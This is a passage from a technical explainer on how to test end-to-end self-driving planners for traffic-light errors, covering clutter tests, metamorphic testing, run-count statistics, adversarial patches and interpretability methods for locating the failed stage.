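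| Vehicles | Parked cars outside the car's path | Plain boxes of the same size |

If the car wrongly goes more often when green lights are added above the other lanes, but not when red ones are, it is probably responding to the colour of the wrong light. If it wrongly goes more often in both cases, the extra lights may be making the arrow harder to recognise. Objects that aren't part of the road can also look like traffic lights. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Tesla's Autopilot once mistook the moon for a yellow light and slowed down on a highway.

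The distractors should not cover the arrow, because the test would then measure the effect of a blocked view instead of clutter. The scene with four distractors should keep the two from the previous level in place and add two more, so that any change in the result comes from the additions. The tester should also repeat the series with many arrangements and at many junctions. Otherwise, one badly placed light could determine the outcome.

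A run with a red arrow counts as a false go if the car crosses the stop line. A run with a green arrow counts as a false stop if the road is clear and the car hasn't set off within, say, five seconds. Some runs should start with the car approaching the line and others with it stopped there. A planner that has learned to stay stopped could pass the standstill test at a red arrow without using the arrow, but it would fail at a green one.

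The five error rates show whether errors increase with clutter. One way to summarise them is to fit the curve

$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = a + bn$$

where $p_n$ is the error rate with $n$ distractors and $b$ measures the effect of each additional one. If the false-go rate rises from 2% with no distractors to 4% with 16, $b$ is about 0.045. The curve uses the data from all five levels at once, but it could hide a sudden jump. A detector limited to a fixed number of objects, for example, might work well until it reaches that limit and then start missing lights.

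### Metamorphic testing

Someone usually has to supply the correct answer for each test scene. Metamorphic testing reduces this work by checking a relation between a system's outputs on two versions of a scene. For instance, adding an irrelevant light must not change the plan. If $\tau_t(s)$ is the planned position at time $t$ in scene $s$, and $s'$ is the same scene with the added light, the relation is

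$$\max_t \lVert \tau_t(s') - \tau_t(s) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for small, harmless differences. A tester can choose it by running the unedited scene many times. This is especially important for diffusion planners, whose paths can vary slightly from run to run.

A planner that ignores traffic lights passes this test, as does one that runs the red arrow both with and without the added light. Testers therefore need a second test that changes the relevant signal and checks that the plan changes with it. If the red arrow turns green and the road is clear, the car should set off.

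Lu and colleagues applied metamorphic testing to four traffic-light detectors. They edited photographs from two public datasets in twelve ways, including adding fog or motion blur, changing the colours of lights and adding more lights. Adding weather effects should not change the detector's output. If an edit moves or recolours a light, the output should change in the same way.

Average precision, a measure that combines missed and false detections, fell by 39.8% on average across all the edits. Edits to the lights themselves lowered it by 36.5% on average, ranging from 17.1% when the lights were made smaller to 63.9% when they were rotated by 90 degrees. Lu and colleagues show the effect of added lights only in a chart, so its exact size isn't clear.

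Lu and colleagues found that detectors sometimes recognised an edited traffic light correctly but missed or mislabelled another light that hadn't changed. Interference between objects would produce this kind of error, but so could visible traces that the edit left in the image. They don't report how often it happened.

Reviewers judged 27.9% of the edited images unnatural on average, and at least 32% of those with added lights. The detectors lost less precision when the researchers removed the unnatural images, so some of the measured drop came from poor editing.

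The added clutter was also mild. Each edited image gained at least one light and at most half as many as it already had. The datasets average only two to three lights per image, so most edited images probably had just one extra. Each new light was a copy of one already in the image, so it often showed the same colour as the others. A test of conflicting signals would need more lights and different colours.

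Lu and colleagues then retrained the detectors with some of the edited images. Precision on edited images rose by 67.5% and stayed about the same on the original ones. The detectors may have improved on difficult scenes, or they may have adapted to the traces left by editing.

Researchers can also generate the relations automatically. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to turn traffic rules into tests for driving systems. It turned the rule that green means go into a test that expects a car approaching an intersection to keep its current speed when a green light appears at the roadside. *AutoMT* notes that this test is wrong for a stationary car, which should start moving.

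Whether the relation holds also depends on which lane the added light governs. In the left-turn example, the waiting car should stay where it is if the new green light is for straight-ahead traffic, but should move if the new light is a green left arrow for its own lane. An automatic test therefore has to specify which lane each added light governs, or it will count correct behaviour as an error.

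The method can also work on networks that output driving commands. Lu and colleagues describe an earlier tool, DeepTest, that used weather effects and geometric changes to test models that predict a steering angle. Zhang and colleagues probably came closest to testing an end-to-end planner with irrelevant signals when they fed false traffic elements to LTF, but they reported its overall score, not whether each false element changed the plan.

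### How many runs a test needs

Suppose clutter doubles the false-go rate from 2% to 4%. To detect this, a tester needs enough runs to distinguish the increase from chance. For two error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent runs in each condition is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The usual choices are a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none ($z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one ($z_{\beta} = 0.84$). The calculation for 2% and 4% is then

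$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0196 + 0.0384)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

| Error rate without clutter | Error rate with clutter | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | about 11,700 |

Clutter doubles the error rate in every row, but the test needs more runs when errors are rarer. Clutter is therefore much easier to study in a research planner that often runs red lights than in a commercial system that rarely does.

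Four types of distractor at four levels each, plus the scene with no distractors, make 17 conditions for each colour of the arrow, or 34 in total. At 1,140 runs per condition, that is 38,760 runs, not counting the controls. UniAD took about 103 seconds per clip in the tests by Yu and colleagues. At that speed, the runs would take about 46 days on one machine, or about a day on 50.

Comparing many conditions also increases the chance of a false positive. If clutter had no effect, 16 comparisons at the 5% level would produce 0.8 apparent effects on average. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 16, which raises the number of runs needed to about 2,090 per condition.

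Testing the same scenes with and without distractors can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If the simulator and planner are otherwise repeatable, only the scenes where the decision changes matter. In the best case, clutter causes errors in an extra 2% of scenes and never corrects one. About 400 scenes, each run twice, would then give an 80% chance of finding at least six changed decisions, all from correct to wrong. Six is enough for significance at the 5% level because, if clutter had no effect, six changes would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The test would need more scenes if clutter sometimes also corrected errors.

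A test in which the car makes no errors still leaves some uncertainty. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 approaches to a red light without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 approaches without an error, or about 47,000 if one error occurs.

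The runs have to be independent, which is often the harder condition to meet. Thirty thousand approaches to the same junction could establish a very low error rate there but provide almost no evidence about the error rate at another junction.

The same arithmetic limits what a regulator could learn from a short track test. If the test required a car to stop at ten red lights in a row, a system with a false-go rate of 7% would pass about half the time. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, but NHTSA can request their test results when it investigates a possible defect, as it did with Tesla. NHTSA could learn about the effect of clutter from those results only if they included the number of approaches, the number of errors and how many other signals were in view.

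### Printed patches and flashing lights

Physical tests avoid the problem of unrealistic images. Pavlitska and colleagues placed printed patterns beneath traffic lights to see whether a detector would mistake red for green. They tested the patterns with a self-driving research car on a restricted site in Karlsruhe. The car used a modular system that combined detections from several cameras with a stored map, so the results don't directly apply to end-to-end planners.

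At medium distances, the system sometimes read a red light as green, and the car did not slow down. Closer to the light, the reading switched between red and green, so the car alternated between driving on and braking hard. When the car was very close, the system read the colour correctly again, but too late to keep the car from stopping past the line.

The patterns changed the colour the system reported under an overcast sky, but only slightly lowered its confidence in bright, clear weather. They also failed when several relevant lights were in view and only one had a pattern beneath it, because the system could still rely on the others. More lights can therefore make a car safer if they govern its lane and show the same signal.

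These experiments show that an object beside a traffic light can change how a detector reads it, even when the light is fully visible. They don't show how often ordinary posters or shop signs do this. Pavlitska and colleagues designed the patterns using full knowledge of the detector's network, so the patterns are much more harmful than a random object.

Flashing emergency lights are a more natural distractor. *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds* (Hope, 2024) describes how researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu tested five commercial camera-based driving systems and four object detectors with 14 patterns of flashing lights. The lights made the detectors' confidence that a vehicle was present fluctuate, particularly in the dark.

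*PaniCar* (2025) compared detector confidence over 30 seconds with a vehicle's emergency lights off and 30 seconds with them on. The frequency of the flashing determined how confidence varied, and in some frames the detector missed the vehicle. Lowering the detection threshold would keep the vehicle detected when confidence drops, but would also produce more false detections.

Testers should use video when they add flashing distractors, because a single photograph could easily miss this effect, depending on when it was taken. It is unclear how an end-to-end planner would respond. One that combines several frames might make up for the affected ones, or the flashing might disturb its features in some other way.

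The study began after NHTSA investigated 16 crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance hit stationary emergency vehicles. But as Hope notes, the researchers did not test a Tesla and don't know whether the effect contributed to those crashes. It is also unclear whether the effect contributed to the Fairfield crash into a parked patrol car.

### Whether simulated results carry over to real roads

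A distractor test with thousands of runs almost has to use simulated images, and a planner may respond differently to those than to real ones. Cao and colleagues measured the difference by giving the planner LTF real images and rendered copies of the same views.

| Images | Accuracy of the road map LTF produces | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, same position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
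| Rendered, changed position | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Rendering made LTF's map of the road and vehicles clearly worse but barely affected its planning score. The score fell much more when the car started from an unfamiliar position. Cao and colleagues conclude that the rendered images preserve the information that matters most for planning.

That conclusion may not hold for traffic lights. The map accuracy covers only drivable road, walkways and vehicles. The planning score includes traffic-light compliance, but even a program that receives no images gets about 99% on that measure. Both numbers might hardly change even if the rendering blurred every distant red light. Cao and colleagues also removed scenes with lens flare or water droplets before rendering, so the test leaves out some of the conditions in which lights are hardest to read.

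A better check would compare the driving system's false-go and false-stop rates on real recordings of junctions with its rates on rendered copies without added distractors. If the rates differ greatly, the simulator is a poor tool for studying how the system responds to traffic lights. If they are similar, the measured effect of clutter is more credible, although the added objects could still look less realistic than the rest of the scene.

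The tester could then repeat the most important comparison with physical lights on a closed track. At three minutes per run, 1,140 runs with no distractors and 1,140 with eight would take 114 hours of driving. About 20 hours would be enough to detect a large effect, such as an increase in false gos from 10% to 20%.

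## How to find which stage failed

Zhang and colleagues show one nuScenes scene at three consecutive time steps, with the route command "go straight" throughout. The light is red at the first step and green at the other two, but the planner VAD plans to drive forward at all three. Their own version of VAD, trained on traffic elements and lane links, stays closer to a standstill under the red light and then speeds up gradually.

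Zhang and colleagues suggest that VAD may ignore such signals because it was not explicitly trained on traffic elements. That is plausible, but the pictures would look the same if VAD had never encoded the light, had encoded it as green, or had responded to a light for another lane.

The plan may not be a false go. VAD plans three seconds ahead. If the time steps are half a second apart, like the labelled nuScenes frames, the light turned green half a second into the plan, and the recorded driver set off too. An investigator should therefore check whether the planned path crosses the stop line before the light changes.

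One possible explanation, unrelated to the light, is that VAD did not detect that the car was standing still. Zhang and colleagues note that VAD's path starts at the wrong speed for a waiting car, and they list ORION, but not VAD, as a planner that receives the car's own state.

### What each explanation predicts

If VAD's features contain no usable trace of the light, changing the light's colour should not change the plan, but making the light larger should help. A larger light should also help if VAD encoded the red light as green, but then the features should encode a green light.

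If VAD ran a red light because it matched lights to lanes incorrectly, it usually followed a green light meant for another lane. It can't have done this if every light in view was red, although it could have treated its own lane as having no signal.

If VAD had the right information but didn't use it, something else probably determined the plan, such as other cars starting to move or the command "go straight". This can happen even with perfect perception, as it did in *DriveZero*.

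The retrained VAD behaves better, but its extra training and inputs could have helped at any stage, so the improvement doesn't show which stage failed.

### Replaying the recording

A replay runs the recorded inputs through the same version of the software. The inputs are the camera images, the route command, and any map, speed data or random seed that the planner uses. If the planner carries features over from earlier frames, the replay has to start several seconds before the error.

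The new path should match the original one. If it doesn't, the cause may be something missing from the recording, such as a delayed frame or random noise. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fixed DiffusionDrive's random seed so that both runs in each comparison used the same noise.

A matching replay shows that the error is repeatable but not why it happens. The tester can then keep the images the same and change another input, such as the driving command. If VAD stops when the command changes to "turn left", and the same light governs both movements, the command affects whether the car goes as well as where it goes.

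In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) ran a small single-camera planner on 9,000 images, using three route commands and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving at about 6 m/s. They compared the results using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the planner's features as a list of 384 numbers, of which at most 24 are nonzero at once.

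The command and motion history accounted for 67% of the variation in these numbers without the image. The image accounted for the remaining third, alone or in combination with the other inputs. That third may be enough to represent a traffic light, but the result shows how much a planner's features can depend on inputs that don't show the light.

### Reading the planner's other outputs

VAD's auxiliary heads cover vehicles, the map and the motion of other road users, so none of them outputs the colour of the light. Still, if they forecast that the cars in the next lane are about to set off, a shortcut is a more likely explanation for the error.

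If the system has a traffic-light head, its output shows what that head detected, which may not be what the planner used. In one case, for example, TransFuser's map was fairly accurate, but its path still cut a corner. What a driver display shows may also differ from what the planner used.

For a planner that scores candidate paths, the candidates and their scores are better evidence because the planner does use them. In one example from Gagvani and colleagues, the planner chose a path that accelerated into a junction from a turn lane at a red light. When they added a small network that corrected the scores using the autoencoder's numbers, the planner chose a stationary path from the same 50 candidates. The original planner had therefore generated a suitable path but scored it too low. Its features probably contained some reason to stop, though that reason could have been the car's low speed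 rather than the light.

The text from a vision-language-action planner can be poor evidence, as ORION's was. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four such planners and measured how far the path moved. From this they subtracted the movement that a mere paraphrase caused:

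$$\Delta = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Changing the meaning moved the path only a little compared with blanking the cameras.

Running a separate model on the same images doesn't reveal which stage failed. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to list facts about a scene, and it missed about a third of the red lights in real images. Even a perfect list would only show what was in the image, not what the planner had encoded.

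### Training a classifier on internal features

To find out whether VAD encoded the light, a tester can train a simple classifier, often called a linear probe, on its features. If $h$ is the list of features for a frame, the classifier computes

$$p(\text{red}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. VAD itself stays fixed. The labels can come from OpenLane-V2.

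A tester can train separate classifiers to predict a traffic light's colour from the image features, the bird's-eye-view features and the features that enter the planner. If accuracy is high for the image features but near chance for the later ones, the network lost the colour in between. The tester can also train a classifier to predict whether the light for the car's own lane is red. If that classifier fails while the others predict every light's colour correctly, the fault is probably in signal assignment.

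A classifier can be accurate even if the features contain no information about the light, because other cues also predict the light. In the invented set of 1,000 moments used earlier to explain shortcuts, the cars in the next lane matched the light 96% of the time, so a classifier could reach 96% accuracy by detecting whether those cars were moving. The classifier should therefore be tested on the 40 moments when the cars and the light conflict, and at junctions absent from its training data.

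In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on driving networks' internal activations to predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. They then subtracted the score of a baseline classifier trained on the raw inputs. The difference shows what the network's processing added. Their study excluded scenes with traffic lights, and the main policies received data about vehicles and the map instead of images, so the results don't show how well planners encode lights.

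In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) made sets of simulated images that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present, and trained classifiers on the features of six small vision-language models. They call a model's wrong answer a perceptual failure if the classifier also failed, and a cognitive failure if the classifier could recover the correct answer. The classifiers' accuracy fell quickly as objects moved further away.

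The study tested models that answer questions instead of driving, and it didn't test the colour of traffic lights. According to the study, a failed linear classifier doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the network may encode it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Even if the classifier succeeds, the planner may not use the information. A single prediction is also weak evidence about a single failure, because a classifier with 90% accuracy is wrong about one frame in ten. The tester should therefore apply it to many red lights that VAD ran and many where it stopped.

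### Editing one object at a time

A counterfactual edit changes only one object in the recorded images. The result is the difference between the paths planned before and after the edit.

The most obvious edit, turning the red light green, is of little use here. VAD already plans to go, so under every explanation it would probably still go. The tester needs edits that might make it stop:

- Enlarging or brightening the red light should help if VAD failed to encode it or misread it.
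- Turning another lane's green light red should help if VAD assigned that light to its own lane.
- Removing the moving cars, or making them stand still, should help if VAD was copying them.

The tester has to make the last two edits separately. If the next lane's light turns red and its cars stop in the same edit, the tester can't tell whether the system assigned the wrong light to its own lane or used the stopped cars as a shortcut.

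Cars need particular care because their lights also matter. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) reports that leaving vehicle lights static changed the tested car's behaviour in about a quarter of difficult simulated scenarios. A stationary car in the edited images should therefore have its brake lights on if a real waiting car would.

Gagvani and colleagues applied this method to traffic lights. Their software proposed and made 615 edits, including 193 that turned green lights red, while the route command and past motion stayed the same. In one example, the planned path changed from driving forward to a full stop. This change is direct evidence that the planner responded to the edited image in that scene.

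Across many scenes, the link between features and braking was weaker. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of the interventions that artificially increased the features most responsive to an added pedestrian, an added stop sign or a light turning red. The correlation between a feature's response to these scene changes and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. A feature that reacts to a red light therefore does not necessarily make the car stop.

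Edits can also fail. Gagvani and colleagues show a failed edit that added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. For *SparseWAM* (2026), two people checked every edited image for incomplete edits, unintended changes to the road or other road users, and visible artefacts. Manalu and colleagues discarded images with faults such as the leftover red glare of a removed car's tail lights. Recolouring a red traffic light could similarly leave its red reflection on a wet road.

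The edit also has to appear in every camera image and past frame that the planner uses. Otherwise, VAD might receive a red light in one image and a green one in another.

Yang and colleagues used some of the most careful controls when they tested how six planners, including LTF and Alpamayo 1.5, responded to removing pedestrians from images. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images and 8.5% of the edited ones. They also applied the same editing to patches of empty road to measure the effect of the editing itself. This moved the planners' paths 5–17% as much as removing a pedestrian did.

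Another control darkened the images to imitate night, which should not have changed the correct path. On average, this moved every planner's path further than removing the pedestrian did. So a small change in VAD's path after an edit to the light would mean little unless it was larger than the change from an irrelevant edit.

The direction in which the path changes matters too. Yang and colleagues found 787 cases in which a planner, given an image without the pedestrian, planned a path within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. Putting the pedestrian back produced clear avoidance in only 15 cases (1.9%). These cases combined artificial input speeds of 4 and 8 m/s with images from a car that was mostly standing still, which may have impaired some planners' performance. For a red light, the equivalent measure is whether the new path ends before the stop line.

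Removing traffic from a scene gives less direct evidence. Jeon and colleagues randomly removed surrounding vehicles in simulation and found that the policies drove worse, even though driving should have become easier. This suggests that the policies relied partly on irrelevant vehicles, but it does not suggest that any policy used those vehicles in place of a traffic light.

### Replacing internal features

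Edits show which object affects the decision, but not where in the network its effect is lost. Activation patching can help with this. The tester runs the network on two versions of a scene, saves the features from one run and inserts some of them into the other. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) gives the effect at layer $\ell$ as

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = M(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}) - M(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}})$$

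where $a_\ell$ stands for the features at that layer and $M$ is a measure of the output. For VAD, $M$ could be the planned distance over three seconds. The "corrupt" run is the original failure, and the "clean" run is an edited version in which VAD stops.

Suppose VAD fails to stop at a red light but stops when the light is made larger. The tester copies the features around the light from the second run into the first. If copying the image features makes VAD stop, the original image features lacked information that the rest of the network could have used. If copying features from the same region at a later layer has no effect, the information has probably moved elsewhere by that layer.

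The method requires a run in which VAD stops. If no edit makes it stop, the tester has no clean features to copy. Features from the retrained VAD are a poor substitute because retraining may have changed what each feature means.

The time a search takes depends on how many cells the tester copies at once. Copying one cell at a time across a 100 by 100 grid at six layers would take 60,000 runs, or about three hours at VAD's speed of 5.7 frames per second. Copying blocks of 10 by 10 cells would take 600 runs, or less than two minutes.

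Copying too little can hide a real effect. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine general vision-language models and found that replacing the features of the last token left 90–98% of the answers unchanged. Replacing the features of the full sequence gave very different results, because the visual information was spread over many image tokens. Inserted features may also conflict with the rest of the scene and produce a combination the network has never encountered.

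No published study seems to have used this kind of replacement to trace a red-light error in an end-to-end planner. In related work, *V-SEAM* (2025) combines edits to single visual attributes with feature replacement in vision-language models. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) inserts recorded features into vision-language-action models and accepts a feature as a mechanism only if the effect also appears when the model acts.

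Jeon and colleagues corrected a driving policy's internal predictions of where other vehicles would go. The plan they decoded from the policy's features then shifted towards a safer path, which is good evidence that the predictions influenced the plan, at least for vehicles.

### Attention and saliency maps

A saliency map colours each part of an image by how much a small change there would alter the output. An attention map shows the weights the network gave to each part. Both are quick to make and easy to inspect, but neither shows what the network encoded. For example, either map could have a bright spot on a red light that VAD read as green.

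In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network to steer from camera images and used attention to highlight regions that might have influenced the steering. Some of these regions turned out to be irrelevant, so Kim and Canny masked the highlighted regions and kept only those whose removal changed the steering.

Later work on vision-language models supports their caution. Theodoridis and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which models often attended to the correct part of an image and still gave the wrong answer. High attention to a light therefore doesn't rule out any of the four explanations. Each attention weight multiplies a value, and later layers may not use that value.

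A dark spot on a saliency map can also mislead. Suppose a planner's probability of stopping is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ rises with the strength of the red signal. Then $p$ changes with $z$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. A saliency map based on this rate would show the light as about 25 times less important when the planner was almost certain to stop because of it than when $p$ was 0.5.

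The maps are still useful for choosing which objects to edit first. If a map of VAD's decision highlights a car in the next lane, removing that car is a sensible early test.

### Supplying and corrupting information

Another way to test for missing information is to supply it from outside. Jain and colleagues kept the planner Drive-JEPA fixed and added a rule that removed candidate paths inconsistent with the supplied facts. For example, when the light was given as red, the rule removed paths that crossed the stop line.

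Facts from the vision-language model raised the score on the second version of NAVSIM by 2.4 points. A control that changed the same frames without consulting the facts also gained a little, and the remaining margin of 2.0 points could be due to chance. With exact facts, the margin over the corresponding control was 3.6 points and statistically clear. Correct facts could therefore supply something the planner's choices were missing, although the facts also covered road edges, other vehicles and free space.

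Giving the model's facts to two learned components also produced no detectable benefit. So if a tester adds "the light is red" to VAD's inputs and VAD still goes, this doesn't prove that VAD already had the information, because the added network may not have learned to use it.

Zhang and colleagues report two controls that bear on why their additions helped. Both use LTF on the second version of NAVSIM, so they are only indirect evidence about VAD on nuScenes.

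The first control is the version of LTF that learned only the locations of lights and signs. It scored 26.2, compared with 25.1 for the original and 28.9 for the full method, so learning the types seems to account for 2.7 of the 3.8 points gained.

However, the control may have changed more than the meaning. Zhang and colleagues say the control learned locations with a distance-based error, whereas the full LTF version learns a heatmap with focal loss. Some of the 2.7-point gap could come from that difference. The types also include signs, so the gap doesn't measure how much the planner gained from distinguishing red from green.

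The other control inserted false traffic elements just before the planner received them. Zhang and colleagues also added noise to the estimated depth and randomly deleted detections. In each test, the score fell gradually but stayed above the original LTF's.

The falling score shows that the planner used the information, since corrupting an input it ignored would have no effect. The score still stayed above the original, which suggests that some of the benefit came from better features in parts of the network the corruption didn't touch. None of the three corruptions turned a red light green, though that test would be the most relevant to VAD's error, especially if it recorded whether each path crossed the stop line.

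### Matching the results to a stage

The table shows the pattern each fault should produce in a case like VAD's. "Colour" refers to a classifier that predicts the colour of the relevant light, and "own lane" refers to one that predicts the signal for the car's own lane.

| Failed stage | Colour | Own lane | Edit that makes the car stop | Replaced features that make it stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
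| Light not encoded | Near chance at every layer | Near chance | Enlarging the red light | Image features around the light |
| Light lost on the way to the planner | Correct in image features, near chance later | Near chance | Perhaps enlarging the red light | Later features, such as the bird's-eye-view grid |
| Colour misread | Wrong, often "green" | Wrong | Making the red light clearer, or removing an object beside it | Image features around the light |
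| Light assigned to the wrong lane | Correct | Wrong when lanes have different signals | Turning the other lane's light red | Features of the other lane's light |
| Light ignored in favour of a shortcut | Correct | Correct | Removing or stopping the moving cars | Features of those cars |
| Light ignored for another reason | Correct | Correct | Possibly none | Features inside the planner, if any |

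Real results may fit more than one row. A planner that reads a distant light unreliably is more likely to copy other cars, so either enlarging the light or removing the cars might make it stop. In that case, improving either the features or the training data could prevent the error.

If the car stops only when the tester changes the route command or the speed data, the cause lies in those inputs or in how the planner weighs them. If no pattern repeats across many similar failures, the original error may have been a borderline decision that small changes could have reversed.

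### What outsiders can do with a commercial system

Owners and journalists can't inspect a commercial network's features or rerun it on edited images, but they can record the road, the driver display and the car's movements in sync, and note the software version. The recording at least shows whether the display had the traffic light's colour right before the car moved.

Repeated drives through one junction can also tell some explanations apart. If the car sets off on red only when cars in the next lane move, it may be copying them or following their green light. Drives where that lane is empty but its light is green help distinguish the two.

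A private track with portable signals is safer and gives much better control. The tester can keep the car's own light red and turn only the neighbouring light green, with no other cars present. If the car repeatedly sets off, the most likely cause is wrong assignment. If it sets off only when a neighbouring car moves and every light stays red, a shortcut is more likely. A track test can't easily distinguish a light the network never encoded from one it encoded and ignored, because the car may behave the same way in both cases.

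### What an investigator should ask for

An investigator with legal powers can ask the manufacturer for the missing evidence. But the answers to NHTSA's questions in PE25012 may not be enough to establish whether an end-to-end planner used the recorded signal state.

| Data | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| Camera images as they entered the network, from at least 30 seconds before the error | Whether the light was visible after cropping and shrinking |
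| Route command, map data, speed and driver inputs | Whether something other than the images caused the movement |
| Traffic-light outputs with their confidence and assigned lane | Whether a detector misread the light or matched it to the wrong lane |
| Planned paths, with all candidates and scores | Whether a stopping path was available |
| The exact software version, able to run on saved inputs | Whether the error repeats, and which edits prevent it |
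| Recordings of the same junction where the car stopped correctly | What differed, and which features to copy |

The runnable software is probably the most useful item, because it can recompute features that the car never stored. If the manufacturer doesn't want to hand over the network, it could run the tests itself under supervision. The investigator should choose the edits and controls before seeing any results, and ask for the path from every run, including those where the edit made no difference.
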